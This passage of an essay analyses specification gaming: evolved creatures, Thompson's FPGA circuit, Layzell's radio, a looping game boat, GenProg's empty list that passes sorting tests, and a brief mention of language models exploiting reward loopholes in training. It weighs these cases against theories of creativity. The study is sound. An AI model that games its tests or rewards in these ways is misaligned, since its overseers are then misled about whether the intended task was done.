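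Sims's falling towers could also evolve through small changes that each raised the score. Suppose the score is the distance that the creature's centre moves along the ground, divided by the ten seconds it lives. A rigid tower of height h that tips over and lies flat moves its centre by about h/2, so it scores about h/20. At any height, a slightly taller tower scores slightly more, so random changes in the size of a block are enough to make progress. Walking needs limbs, joints and a controller that moves them in the right order. A creature with only some of these may not move at all, and would then score no better than a creature with none. Still, once Sims had closed the loophole, some creatures evolved to walk, crawl and hop.

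Peter Krcah later tried to breed creatures that jump, and Lehman and colleagues report how two of his measures failed. The first was the greatest height reached by the creature's centre of gravity. It produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground, but it occasionally produced tall towers that stood still. If the weight is spread evenly, a 15-centimetre creature has its centre of gravity at 7.5 centimetres, and a 7-centimetre jump raises it to 14.5. A motionless tower 29 centimetres tall would get the same score.

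Krcah's second measure, meant to rule out the towers, was the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. A tower that stands still scores nothing. Very tall creatures soon scored nearly ten times higher than the earlier jumpers, but when Krcah watched them, they were not jumping. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first, and swung the foot up into the air. The foot of a 70-centimetre pole can rise about 70 centimetres this way, ten times the height of the earlier jumps, and a longer pole gives a higher score.

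The second failure came from a small detail in the wording of Krcah's measure, which followed the block that had been lowest at the start. Sims had scored jumping by the height of the creature's lowest part. If that means whichever part is lowest at any given moment, a somersault doesn't raise the score, because the head is near the ground when the foot is in the air.

In another case from the same collection, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve small neural networks that could learn during their lifetime which objects were food and which were poison. Some networks scored very well although they had almost no connections and ignored most of what they could sense. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could treat each object as the opposite of the last one. This exploit required a memory of only one event, instead of the intended memory for each kind of object.

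Searches don't always find loopholes first. Krcah's first measure usually produced real jumpers and only sometimes towers, even though growing a tower looks like the easier change. A collection of surprises will also contain more cases where the exploit was easy to reach than cases where the search missed it. Still, the creatures show that an exploit can look clever and be the easiest thing for a search to find. We can explain Krcah's results without supposing that the search had any idea what a jump was or how to fake one.

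### "It is only search"

People who dismiss exploits as "only search" seldom spell out the argument. It could run like this:

1. The system found the exploit by search.
2. Whatever a system finds by search, it finds without understanding why it works.
3. To solve a problem, a system has to understand why its solution works.
4. So the system did not solve a problem when it found the exploit.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise is true of every case so far. But that is because the definition of search is broad enough to include planning.

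The second premise is too strong. The toy track and the jumping creatures show that a search *can* succeed without understanding, not that every search does. In a well-known puzzle, two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the solver must decide whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. The solver could try arrangements almost endlessly, or notice that the missing corners have the same colour and that every domino covers one square of each colour, so it cannot be done. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, discussed this puzzle in their 1975 Turing Award lecture. They suggested that the second method may also be a search, through ways of representing the problem instead of ways of placing dominoes, which would mean that a search can find understanding.

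The same lecture, published in 1976, contains the main objection to the third premise. Under Newell and Simon's heuristic search hypothesis, systems that work with symbols, including people, solve problems by generating possible solutions and modifying them step by step until one passes a test. They based it partly on studies of people thinking aloud while working on a task. If people solve problems by search, then the argument that a boat does not solve problems because "it is only search" would also prove that mathematicians do not solve problems.

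This objection is serious, but it has limits. Newell and Simon offered the hypothesis as a generalisation from evidence, not a theorem. It is about symbol systems, and a neural network that steers a boat is not obviously one. The hypothesis also doesn't specify who sets the test. The boat was tested on its score, so at most it solved the problem of collecting points, which its designers never meant to pose.

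A defender of the search reading can grant all this and argue that the important question is how much the searcher knows before it tries anything. Newell and Simon made most of this argument themselves. They held that intelligence lies in choosing well what to try next, and that the amount of search doesn't measure it. To solve AX + B = CX + D, one can guess values of X and check them, or collect the terms and divide, with no wrong guesses. They also noted that chess grandmasters seldom considered more than a hundred lines of play, while the programs of the time might consider a million.

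On this version, the dispute is about degree. We can measure it roughly by comparing the number of trials the system needed with the 1/p that blind sampling would need, and then asking where the saving came from. With the switches, the number fell from 10³⁰ to 101, but the whole saving came from the display, and the searcher knew nothing. Sims's towers are much the same, because the changes were random and the saving came from the score. The search reading seems right about them, and the word "only" is fair.

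Systems that learn are harder to judge, because they gain knowledge as they train. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way*, David Silver, one of the DeepMind researchers behind AlphaGo, describes learning by self-play as millions of "micro discoveries" stacked on top of each other, and he considers the process itself creative for that reason. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a later program. In 40 days of training, it found the corner patterns that human players had refined over thousands of years. It then replaced some of them with its own, which professionals now study.

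What a system knows "before it tries" depends on which attempt is meant. AlphaGo Zero had little to go on before training, but a great deal before any particular move in a game late in training. The toy boat also knows something before each lap, since it has an estimate of 33 for going left. This is very little knowledge, and if the target moved to the other branch, the estimate would mislead the boat until new trips corrected it. Silver's argument works well for a system whose discoveries build on each other, but hardly at all for one that, like the boat, has only stored two numbers.

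Understanding is harder to date in language models, because they have learned a great deal before the training in which they exploit a loophole. The simulator built by Deng and colleagues takes the initial rate of exploits as a measured input. It predicts when training will spread an exploit that the model already sometimes writes, but it doesn't explain why the model first wrote the exploit, which is where any prior knowledge would have mattered.

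## A circuit that used the physics of its chip

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to design an electronic circuit. The algorithm had none of the prior knowledge that makes language models hard to judge, yet it produced a circuit that Thompson could only partly explain. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) is his original account.

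He worked with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of many small cells whose wiring a user can change by loading a new string of bits. Every candidate ran on the real chip, so its score depended on real voltages, not a simulator's model of them.

### The task and the search

The circuit received a square wave, a voltage that jumps back and forth between high and low, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. Its output was supposed to settle at 5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other. A clock would make this trivial, because the circuit could count the ticks in each cycle, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell reacts within about 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle lasts 0.1 milliseconds at 10 kHz and 1 millisecond at 1 kHz, roughly 20,000 and 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

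Thompson used a corner of the chip with 10 × 10 cells. Each cell could take signals from its four neighbours, combine them with a logical function and pass signals on. Each cell needed 18 bits to configure, so a string of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit. The algorithm started with 50 random strings. In each generation it kept the best one unchanged and replaced the other 49 with offspring of high-ranking strings, changing an average of 2.7 bits per string. It ran for about 5,000 generations.

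The search ran 50 × 5,000 = 250,000 tests. At five seconds each, they would take 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks, which fits Thompson's report that the experiment took two to three weeks. There are 2¹⁸⁰⁰, or roughly 7 × 10⁵⁴¹, possible strings, so the search tried at most one in 3 × 10⁵³⁶. This ratio alone doesn't show how hard it was to find a working circuit, because nobody knows what share of the strings would work, and many strings describe circuits that behave alike. But none of the 50 random circuits showed any ability to do the task. The best of them put out a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise.

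In each test, the circuit heard five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and an integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. Write i for the reading at the end of a burst. Apart from a constant factor, the fitness function was

fitness = | k₁ × (sum of i over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (sum of i over the 10 kHz bursts) |.

A circuit therefore scored well if its average output differed a lot between the tones. Because the score used the absolute value of this difference, either tone could produce the higher output. The population switched from one arrangement to the other partway through.

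The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than 1 percent, but the difference was necessary. When Thompson set both to 1, slight frequency effects in the measurement gave a small positive score to a circuit that simply connected its output to its input, and evolution got stuck on this useless wire. He adjusted the constants until the wire scored zero. This was a small case of a score rewarding the wrong thing, and he had to fix it before evolution could produce the famous result.

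He also had to find a score that rose in small steps. His earlier attempts had checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 1 from a 0, and they failed. Suppose an early circuit averages 4.9 volts for one tone and 4.7 for the other. Both outputs count as a logical 1, so the circuit scores zero under the threshold rule, but with a graded score it gets some credit for the 0.2-volt difference, and selection can then favor circuits that widen it.

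After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input. By generation 1,100, its output was almost perfectly steady for the 1 kHz tone but still copied the other tone. By generation 1,400, this partial success was gone, and the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with very strange waveforms. The circuit then improved gradually. Thompson says its waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem absurd to a digital designer. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

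### What the finished circuit needed

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced the wiring and excluded everything with no path to the output. Then a program picked cells at random, fixed each one's function at a constant 0 or 1, and repeated the test. If the score dropped, the program undid the change. Some cells had so little influence that the test detected it only when several were fixed at once, so Thompson did part of this work by hand, watching an oscilloscope for minutes at a time.

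Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of these could not influence the output through the normal wiring. Holding the ones in the top left corner constant caused small defects, such as occasional stray pulses or a short delay. Holding one in the bottom right corner constant degraded the circuit badly, although its function's output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested these cells might act on their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

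The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. During evolution the chip's case was at 31 °C, give or take 5 degrees, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. In both cases the output for one of the tones flickered to the wrong level a small fraction of the time.

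Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked "only in the specific temperature conditions in the lab", which overstates its sensitivity to temperature. Temperature shifted the frequencies at which the output changed. At 31 °C the output was steady at 5 volts for any tone above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for any tone below 1.6 kHz, so these frequencies could shift somewhat before either test tone was affected.

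Thompson expected that the circuit might depend on the particular piece of silicon. He moved the final population to a different region of the same chip, where the best circuit lost about 7 percent of its fitness. Another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of perfect there, and evolution restored perfect performance within 100 generations, or about seven hours of testing. The circuit also performed worse on a different chip of the same model.

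### A pulse length with nothing to store it

In 1999 Thompson and Paul Layzell published a longer analysis. They drew the working cells as an ordinary logic diagram with three parts, A, B and C. A and B contain feedback loops, in which a gate's output eventually affects its own input. Whenever the incoming wave is high, other gates block these loops. Every gate in A and B then settles to a fixed value within 20 nanoseconds, and C holds the output steady.

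The output changes only just after the input drops from high to low. Thompson and Layzell therefore tried single pulses, which the circuit had never received during evolution. After a pulse of 50 microseconds (half a cycle of the 10 kHz tone) the output was high, and after one of 500 microseconds it was low. The output reached the right level within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end. Somehow it depended on how long the pulse had lasted, even though the circuit was completely inactive during the pulse.

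They found this hard to believe and looked for hidden activity. Power consumption fell to its resting level during a pulse. They brought internal signals out to a pin one at a time and saw none of them change. They also built a small detector on the chip for pulses too short to see from outside, and it found none.

Then they tried to reproduce the behaviour elsewhere. A computer simulation of the circuit never told the tones apart, although they varied its delays and capacitances extensively. A copy built from separate chips, with gates made the same way and similar relative delays, didn't work either.

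They found a better clue in the evolutionary record when they went back to the first ancestor whose behaviour depended on frequency at all. After a pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate. The two circuits have identical logic diagrams. The mutations had only changed things like where a cell took an input it did not use.

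This explains most of the final circuit. When a pulse ends, the loops in A start to oscillate, and for about 100 nanoseconds the oscillation depends on the pulse's length. B and C turn this difference into a steady output, and a simulation of this stage works. The puzzling disconnected cells lie on or beside the signals' route from A to B and C. Changing the delays on that route in the simulation has much the same effect as tampering with those cells, so they probably fine-tune the timing.

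Thompson and Layzell could not explain how A starts in a different state after a long pulse than after a short one. They ruled out hidden switching and self-heating, among other causes. They guessed that a parasitic capacitance, a part of the chip that stores a little charge though it wasn't designed to, slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), still call this only a possibility.

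Popular retellings usually treat the disconnected cells as the mystery instead. According to Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007), the circuit used 37 gates, five of them were disconnected, and disabling any one of the five left it unable to tell the tones apart. In his paper, Thompson reports 32 cells and writes that some of the disconnected ones had only a small effect. Damn Interesting also says that "no one had the foggiest notion how it worked" and suggests magnetic flux as the likely link between the cells. By then the 1999 analysis had explained most of the circuit and traced the remaining puzzle to the timing in A.

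### Repeating the experiment

For about two decades, hardly anyone could repeat the work. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter explain in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021) that the manufacturer discontinued Thompson's chip soon after his experiments. Makers of later chips stopped publishing what the configuration bits did, partly for security reasons, so an evolutionary algorithm could no longer manipulate them directly. Work resumed after hobbyists and researchers decoded the configuration format of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern chip.

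Whitley and colleagues repeated an earlier Thompson experiment, in which the task was to produce pulses at a set rate. They loaded their best evolved circuit onto three other chips of the same model. It produced no output on two of them and ran at a different frequency on the third. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped, and normal behaviour returned once the chip cooled.

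This is a much worse failure than Thompson's 7 percent, but the comparison is loose because he had moved his circuit within one chip and the task was different. Evolution also can't be the cause of all the variation between chips, because a simple oscillator that Whitley and colleagues designed by hand ran at 9.37 to 9.91 MHz across four chips.

The evolved oscillator is arguably a better example of gaming than Thompson's circuit. Its score depended only on the number of pulses in one second, although anyone who asks for an oscillator with a given frequency presumably wants evenly spaced pulses. The best circuit produced the right number of pulses at irregular intervals, and its rate drifted by as much as 100 Hz when it was measured again.

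A year later, Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan, at Leipzig University, evolved the tone discriminator itself on an iCE40 chip and described it in *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022). They could load over 130 times more configurations per second than earlier approaches. One such experiment can need 250,000 reconfigurations, according to the same group's *Reduction of Bitstream Size for Low-Cost iCE40 FPGAs* (2022). In Whitley's set-up, where each configuration took about 3.5 seconds to load, the loading alone would have taken ten days.

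*Evolution in Materio* describes a looser variant without logic gates, in which researchers evolved a device to distinguish 100 Hz from 5 kHz using the physics of a different material. The device's score was the percentage of samples in which its output was on the correct side of 0.1 volts. Some but not all of the attempts succeeded, so a search like this one can work even when the score depends on a threshold. Whether it works probably depends on how often a random configuration produces output on the correct side of that threshold.

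### The evolved radio

Layzell ran an experiment whose outcome was much closer to specification gaming. He had built a board on which an evolutionary algorithm could connect components through programmable switches, and he wanted the algorithm to connect ten transistors into a 25 kHz oscillator. Engineers normally set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor, but he provided none.

Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so Layzell's preliminary runs made no progress when he rewarded only oscillation. He then also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was just noise, to give evolution something to start from. The rest of the score depended on how close the frequency was to 25 kHz and how steady it stayed over 20 readings taken within 2 milliseconds. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency.

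Some other circuits scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed a weak signal with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. Bird and Layzell conclude that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The waves were apparently steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. Tracks on the printed circuit board served as the aerial and were attached to an open switch, which had an extremely high resistance. Holding a hand near such a circuit raised its output voltage.

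This fits the definition of a loophole well. Layzell wanted circuits that generate an oscillation, but these relayed one from the computers, which he had not anticipated. He had guarded against another stray signal, the 50 Hz hum of the British mains, by giving no credit as oscillation to frequencies below 60 Hz. He also knew that the score would reward amplified noise.

Other circuits on the board relied on other equipment in the room. Some worked only while the oscilloscope that measured them was plugged in, because they used it as a path to ground. Some stopped oscillating when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again when the algorithm reloaded them and set the switches in the same order as before, whether the iron was on or off, but a different order didn't work.

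Bird and Layzell nevertheless treat the radio as an achievement. They argue that it is only the second device to have constructed a new kind of sensor as natural evolution does, by putting existing parts to a new use. The cybernetician Gordon Pask built the first in 1958. He put electrodes into a solution of iron salts, where metal threads grew along the paths of the strongest current, and he increased the current whenever the device behaved as he wanted. In about half a day it could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone.

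According to Bird and Layzell, a simulation could not practically have produced either device, because a programmer has to specify in advance which influences can reach a sensor. That seems right about sensors, since a simulated circuit can't pick up signals from a computer that nobody put into the program. Simulations can still produce other surprises, as the overflowing brake simulator did.

Bird guessed that a single mutation probably made the circuit sensitive to radio frequencies. If so, selection kept the mutation because it raised the score, and the circuit didn't have to figure anything out. Boing Boing's popular account, *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002), quotes this guess but again adds some drama by remarking that nobody knows how the circuit "figured out" that a track would work as an antenna.

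### Whether Thompson's circuit was gaming

By the definitions used so far, Thompson's circuit is an innovation because it scored almost perfectly and separated the tones as he wanted, in a way he had not foreseen. He wanted evolution to use the natural behaviour of the silicon freely, so he imposed no clock, no division into modules and no ban on feedback loops.

The circuit failed only at things the test did not require, such as working on another chip or in a cold room. Despite its score, it would be nearly worthless to a manufacturer who needs ten thousand identical units, and a manufacturer who had used Thompson's test without considering this would have found a loophole. Thompson had considered it, and he called overfitting to the exact conditions of evolution the outstanding problem with his approach. He moved the circuit to measure the overfitting.

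The circuit was robust only to roughly the variation it had met in testing. It handled the ten-degree temperature range to which the population had been exposed, and Thompson wrote that no one could reasonably expect more. He proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and later built such a set-up, which he named the Evolvatron. In a later project, Garvie, Flascher and colleagues, including Thompson, required circuits to work in several areas of a chip (*Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers*). Both approaches add the missing requirement to the specification, which is also how one would fix a loophole.

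There is a good case for calling the result creative, since an engineer who had designed the circuit by hand would get credit for originality. Bird and Layzell point out that conventional design rules would have forbidden both the feedback loops and the timing mechanism. To plan such a circuit on paper, an engineer would need equations for the interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in it. That is impractical, so engineers restrict themselves to designs they can analyse. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that his circuit used much less silicon than a human design would, though he admitted that a genius might prove him wrong. The circuit also handled single pulses and frequencies that were not used during its evolution.

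But Thompson himself gave the best argument for the other side. Logic gates are amplifiers that digital designers agree to use only in their fully on and fully off states. "Evolution does not 'know' that this was the intention of the designers", he wrote, so it uses whatever the transistors happen to do. A human engineer would have to set aside years of training to use the gates as amplifiers, whereas the algorithm had no such training and compared digital and analogue circuits only by their scores. Much of the surprise at the result therefore comes from engineers' habit of treating gates as digital.

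I think the search reading better explains how the circuit came about. Only the score guided the search, and Thompson had to fix the score twice before the search made progress. A random change first made a circuit sensitive to frequency. It left the logic diagram unchanged, and neither an engineer nor the algorithm could have predicted its effect. But this reading wrongly treats the chip's physics as a gap that Thompson left open by mistake.

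## Which definitions of creativity an exploit meets

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what counts as creative, so explaining how Thompson's circuit arose does not settle whether it was creative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) notes that people call persons, processes and products creative. Most definitions begin with the product, so three products make useful test cases, because they served their designers so differently. The boat earned points by going in a loop instead of racing, the circuit told two tones apart as Thompson wanted, and the empty list passed the tests for a sorting program without sorting anything.

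### Original and effective

Psychologists who define creativity usually require a product to be new and useful in some way. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger examined the history of this "standard definition" in 2012 and summarized it as originality plus effectiveness. Lehman and colleagues adopt it to avoid a "semantic and philosophical quagmire".

Whether an exploit meets the definition depends on what "effective" means. It could mean raising the score or giving the designers what they wanted. The circuit was effective in both senses. The boat, which outscored human players, and the empty list, which passed its tests, were effective only in the first.

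Lehman and colleagues first apply the definition to living things, where this problem doesn't arise. One of their examples is feathers, which probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds to fly. Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal leave offspring. Unless one believes in a creator, nobody wanted anything else from it, so there is only one standard of effectiveness. With a fitness function there is a second standard, which is whether the result is what the person who wrote the function hoped to get.

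The standard used to judge effectiveness can change whether an exploit counts as creative. Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, propose scoring creativity as a weighted geometric mean of originality and effectiveness. If the empty list scores 0.9 for originality and the two weights are equal, an effectiveness score of 1 gives it a creativity score of √(0.9 × 1), or about 0.95. An effectiveness score of 0 gives √(0.9 × 0), which is zero and would be zero at any level of originality. An ordinary average would give 0.45 in that second case.

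Lehman and colleagues' comparison with lawyers seems to favour the score as the standard, because a tax scheme can be creative even though no legislature wanted it. But the scheme is effective because it saves the lawyer's client money, and the person who writes a specification is in the position of both the legislature and the client. A closer comparison would be a lawyer who is paid by the page and files thousands of useless pages. Some people would call that ingenious too, but they would mean that it worked for the lawyer. The boat gains nothing from its points, so it is comparable to the lawyer only if we treat the score as the boat's goal.

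In *Explicating 'creativity'*, Livingston defends judging a creative act by the creator's goal, and defines creativity as originality in devising an effective means to an end, whether the end is good, bad or indifferent. Livingston compares three high jumpers. Valeriy Brumel set six world records with the familiar straddle technique, so his jumps were exceptional but not creative. Dick Fosbury found a new technique, going over the bar backwards, and Debbie Brill independently developed a similar one about two years later. Both were creative, although only Fosbury was first. By this standard, a program that drove the CoastRunners course faster than anyone else would resemble Brumel, and the circling boat would be closer to Fosbury.

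Livingston accepts some unattractive consequences. A sadist who invents a device that inflicts unprecedented pain counts as creative, and a chess novice who wants to lose and works out that bringing the king out early helps counts as mildly creative. The novice's trick is much like the empty list, since both achieve something easy that hardly anyone would want.

The novice does want to lose, however. Livingston's definition refers to an agent who uses a means intentionally, but GenProg, the program that produced the empty list, had no intentions in any ordinary sense. An observer therefore has to choose whether to judge the list as a means of passing the tests or as a means of sorting.

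Other attempts to repair the value condition leave the same choice open. The philosopher Berys Gaut requires a creative thing to be good of its kind, so a new method of torture can qualify by being good as torture. The empty list is useless as a sorted list but excellent as an output that passes those particular tests, and Gaut's condition doesn't specify which kind to use. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird drop the value condition. They would call an elaborate torture device creative even if it killed its victims too quickly to satisfy its maker, provided it was new and its maker produced it in the right way. If they are right, an exploit's uselessness doesn't count against it, and whether a new exploit is creative depends on how the system found it.

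### Ignoring the rules and changing them

Margaret Boden, a philosopher especially influential among people who study creative computers, requires a creative idea to be new, surprising and valuable. It has to be new only to its creator. Programmers had certainly written functions that return an empty list before GenProg did, but GenProg's could still count as new, just as Newton's calculus would have been creative even if Leibniz had got there first. Surprise depends on who is surprised, so Lehman and colleagues treat it as part of the experimenter's subjective experience. They also warn that readers who already know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was.

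Boden distinguishes three ways of arriving at new ideas. Combinational creativity puts old ideas together, such as a horse and wings. The other two involve what she calls a conceptual space, a set of basic elements with rules for combining them. In exploratory creativity, a person finds something the rules already allowed. Dickens did this when he described Scrooge with seven adjectives, since English grammar sets no limit on their number. In transformational creativity, a person changes the rules and gets a result that was impossible before. Schoenberg dropped the rule that a piece of music begins and ends in the same key, and Kekulé found the ring structure of benzene by giving up the assumption that a molecule must be an open chain.

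Schoenberg and Kekulé were transformational because they gave up rules they had worked under. The boat never had a rule about finishing the race, so it is more accurate to say that it was never confined to the designers' space than that it transformed it. Exploits can still look transformational because they fall outside what the designers had considered.

The fact that the game always allowed circling does not rule out a change of concept, since Schoenberg's piano also had all its keys before he wrote atonal music. He changed a set of learned rules that had kept him and other composers to a small part of what a piano can do. A learning program could go through something similar. If a boat had first learned to race, so that it hardly ever turned back, and had then abandoned this habit to circle in the lagoon, it would at least have had a habit to change, although calling that a change of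 concept would still overstate the change.

Thompson removed the usual restrictions of digital design before the search for his circuit began. If anyone transformed the conceptual space of circuit design, it was Thompson, and the algorithm then explored the resulting space.

Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, makes Boden's idea more exact. The framework starts with a universe of all possible concepts, including unfinished ones, and adds three sets of rules:

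- Membership rules determine which concepts belong to the conceptual space, such as what counts as a sonata.
- Traversal rules determine how a particular creator gets from one concept to the next.
- Evaluation rules determine how good a concept is.

Boden had not clearly separated the rules of a style from a creator's way of working within it. Separating them lets the framework describe two composers who write in the same style but work differently. It also allows for pieces that fit the style but that one composer's way of working could never produce.

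Wiggins lets the traversal rules range over the whole universe, not just the conceptual space, to describe behaviour that is "not completely well-behaved". If they lead to a concept that the membership rules exclude, Wiggins calls the result aberration. This describes many exploits well. For the boat, the universe is every way of steering that the game allows, and the membership rules define what counts as racing. Reinforcement learning supplies the traversal rules, and the points supply the evaluation. Training led to a high-scoring loop outside the space of races. The empty list is also an aberration, since a program that returns it for every input doesn't sort.

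In Wiggins's model, these exploits differ from AlphaGo's Move 37, which was unexpected but not an aberration, because it was still a legal move made to win a game of Go. Some exploits aren't aberrations either. The optical system with the absurdly thick lens was still a lens system. Its problem was its value, so the fault lay in the evaluation rules.

The boat also differs from a composer who breaks with a style. In Wiggins's framework the search can draw on all three sets of rules, so the composer may know the style very well. The boat's training used the points and a learning procedure, but the rule about what counts as a race existed only in the designers' minds. The loop is therefore an aberration by the designers' standards, but the rules used in the boat's training excluded nothing.

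*Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* (2024) identifies eleven possible ways to map Wiggins's framework onto a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task in terms of states, actions and rewards. It evaluates three of them in detail. Whether an exploit leaves the conceptual space depends on how that space is defined. The boat cannot leave a space that contains every sequence of actions the game allows, but it leaves a space that contains only races on its first lap of the lagoon. Similarly, Thompson's circuit was well inside the space of chip configurations he had set up but outside the space of conventional digital designs.

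In *A closer look at creativity as search*, Ritchie summarises Wiggins's approach as treating the creation of concepts as a very general search process. On this view, as on Newell and Simon's, coming from a search doesn't make the boat's loop uncreative.

### Blind variation

One theory of creativity treats a lack of guidance as an advantage. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention, in which people try ideas without knowing which will succeed and keep the ones that do. Simonton, the theory's best-known supporter, reviews its history in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022). Campbell never defined "blind" precisely, and his later replacement, "unjustified", did not catch on. He didn't mean "random". Simonton once treated the two words as equivalent but now considers this a mistake.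 Someone who tries the keys on a ring in order is not choosing at random, but is blind in Campbell's sense if nothing suggests which key will fit.

Simonton measures the creativity of an idea with three numbers between 0 and 1:

- p is the initial probability that the person comes up with the idea. An idea that comes to mind at once has p = 1.
- u is its utility, such as the share of the requirements that it turns out to meet.
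- v is how much the person knew about that utility beforehand, from nothing (0) to full expertise (1).

The creativity c of the idea is then

c = (1 − p)u(1 − v).

The three factors are originality, usefulness and surprise. In Simonton's example, a rather original and very useful idea that began as an informed hunch has p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5. Its creativity is only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.41. Because the factors are multiplied, an idea that completely lacks any one of them scores zero.

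We can use the formula to compare two ways of finding the empty list. Suppose GenProg and a human tester each had an initial probability of 0.01 of coming up with it, and that it passes every test, so p = 0.01 and u = 1 for both. GenProg has no information about how the list will score, so v = 0. The tester has read the tests, noticed that they check only the order of the numbers, and is almost certain that an empty list will pass, so v = 0.9. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) Then

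GenProg: c = 0.99 × 1 × 1 = 0.99

tester: c = 0.99 × 1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.10.

The tester found the same loophole by understanding it and gets about a tenth of the credit. This is no accident of the numbers. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, already argues in its subtitle that creativity is inversely related to "sightedness", the opposite of blindness. The later article defines sightedness as s = puv. Since s cannot be greater than p, and c cannot be greater than 1 − p,

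s ≤ 1 − c.

An idea with a creativity of 0.9 can therefore have a sightedness of at most 0.1. But not every blind idea is creative. A random change that breaks a program has no utility, so both its sightedness and its creativity are zero.

The boat's loop gets a high creativity score only when the boat first finds it. Before training, the boat was unlikely to steer around the lagoon in exactly the right way, and it had no information about what doing so would earn. After training, both p and v are close to 1, so another lap has almost no creativity. *Scientific Creativity*, an article that uses the same three numbers, sorts ideas into eight types. Two of these are forms of expertise, and the trained boat's loop seems to belong to one of them. Thompson's circuit scores high on the formula because it was improbable at the start, worked almost perfectly and came from an algorithm that could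 not predict which changes would help.

The formula strongly favours calling exploits creative, but it fits these systems poorly. Simonton describes p, u and v as subjective quantities in one person's head. The factor 1 − v is meant to measure surprise, or how much the person learns when the idea turns out to work. A classic evolutionary algorithm has no expectations about its results, so it always gets the maximum value for this factor, as a pair of dice would. This contributes a good deal to GenProg's score of 0.99.

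The value of u also depends on whose standard applies. Simonton distinguishes a creator's own judgement of an idea from other people's, and bases the theory on the creator's, because creators first have to decide what is worth showing to anyone. GenProg's closest equivalent to its own judgement is the tests, which give u = 1. The researchers wanted a working program, so they would say u = 0, which makes c zero as well.

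### Agency, skill and Goodyear's rubber

Several philosophers think that blindness counts against creativity. A snowflake can be new and beautiful, but few people would call it creative, because nobody made it. Most people also wouldn't admire a snowboarder's creativity if the tracks happened to form a pattern visible only from the air. Gaut and others conclude that a creative product has to come from an agent, and some add that the agent must have intended it. They argue that "creative" is a term of praise, and we don't praise people for accidents.

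Paul and Stokes argue more generally in *Attributing Creativity* that nothing is creative unless the right kind of process produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an arrangement of stones on a beach. Someone who admires it as creative and then learns that waves put the stones there may still find it beautiful, but can no longer call it creative. Similarly, a programmer who submitted an empty list as a joke would probably get some credit for wit, but would lose it after admitting to having deleted lines at random. Those who favor the search reading rely on this reaction when they explain how an exploit came about and expect our admiration to fade.

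Gaut calls the missing ingredient "flair". Helliwell, in *Can AI Create with flair?*, breaks it down into four conditions, each of which excludes a particular kind of case:

- The maker must have a relevant purpose, which excludes someone who knocks a pot of paint onto a canvas.
- The maker must show some understanding or skill, which excludes a mechanical search through all the possible combinations.
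- The maker must use judgement in applying any rules, which excludes painting by numbers.
- The maker must be able to evaluate the work, which excludes a chimpanzee that paints over a good picture unless a trainer takes it away.

Gaut's example of a mechanical search is Charles Goodyear's discovery of vulcanisation, the process that makes raw rubber durable. He takes the example from David Novitz, another philosopher of art. Goodyear mixed raw rubber with one available material after another until something worked. Gaut says the discovery was original and valuable but not creative, because it showed no understanding or skill. If Gaut is right, evolved exploits are unlikely to count as creative, since Goodyear at least knew why he was mixing the materials.

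Helliwell has several objections to the Goodyear example. According to Novitz, Goodyear made the discovery when he accidentally dropped a mixture onto a hot surface, so it was partly luck, which the condition about purpose already covers. Goodyear also had no system. He tried materials as they came to hand and kept what worked, which is blind variation, not a mechanical search. And he had a good idea of what he was looking for; otherwise he might have scraped off the ruined mixture and thrown it away. Gaut himself allows creators to make skilful use of chance. Livingston, who requires only that a creator devise an original and effective means, lists Goodyear's work among uncontroversial creative achievements.

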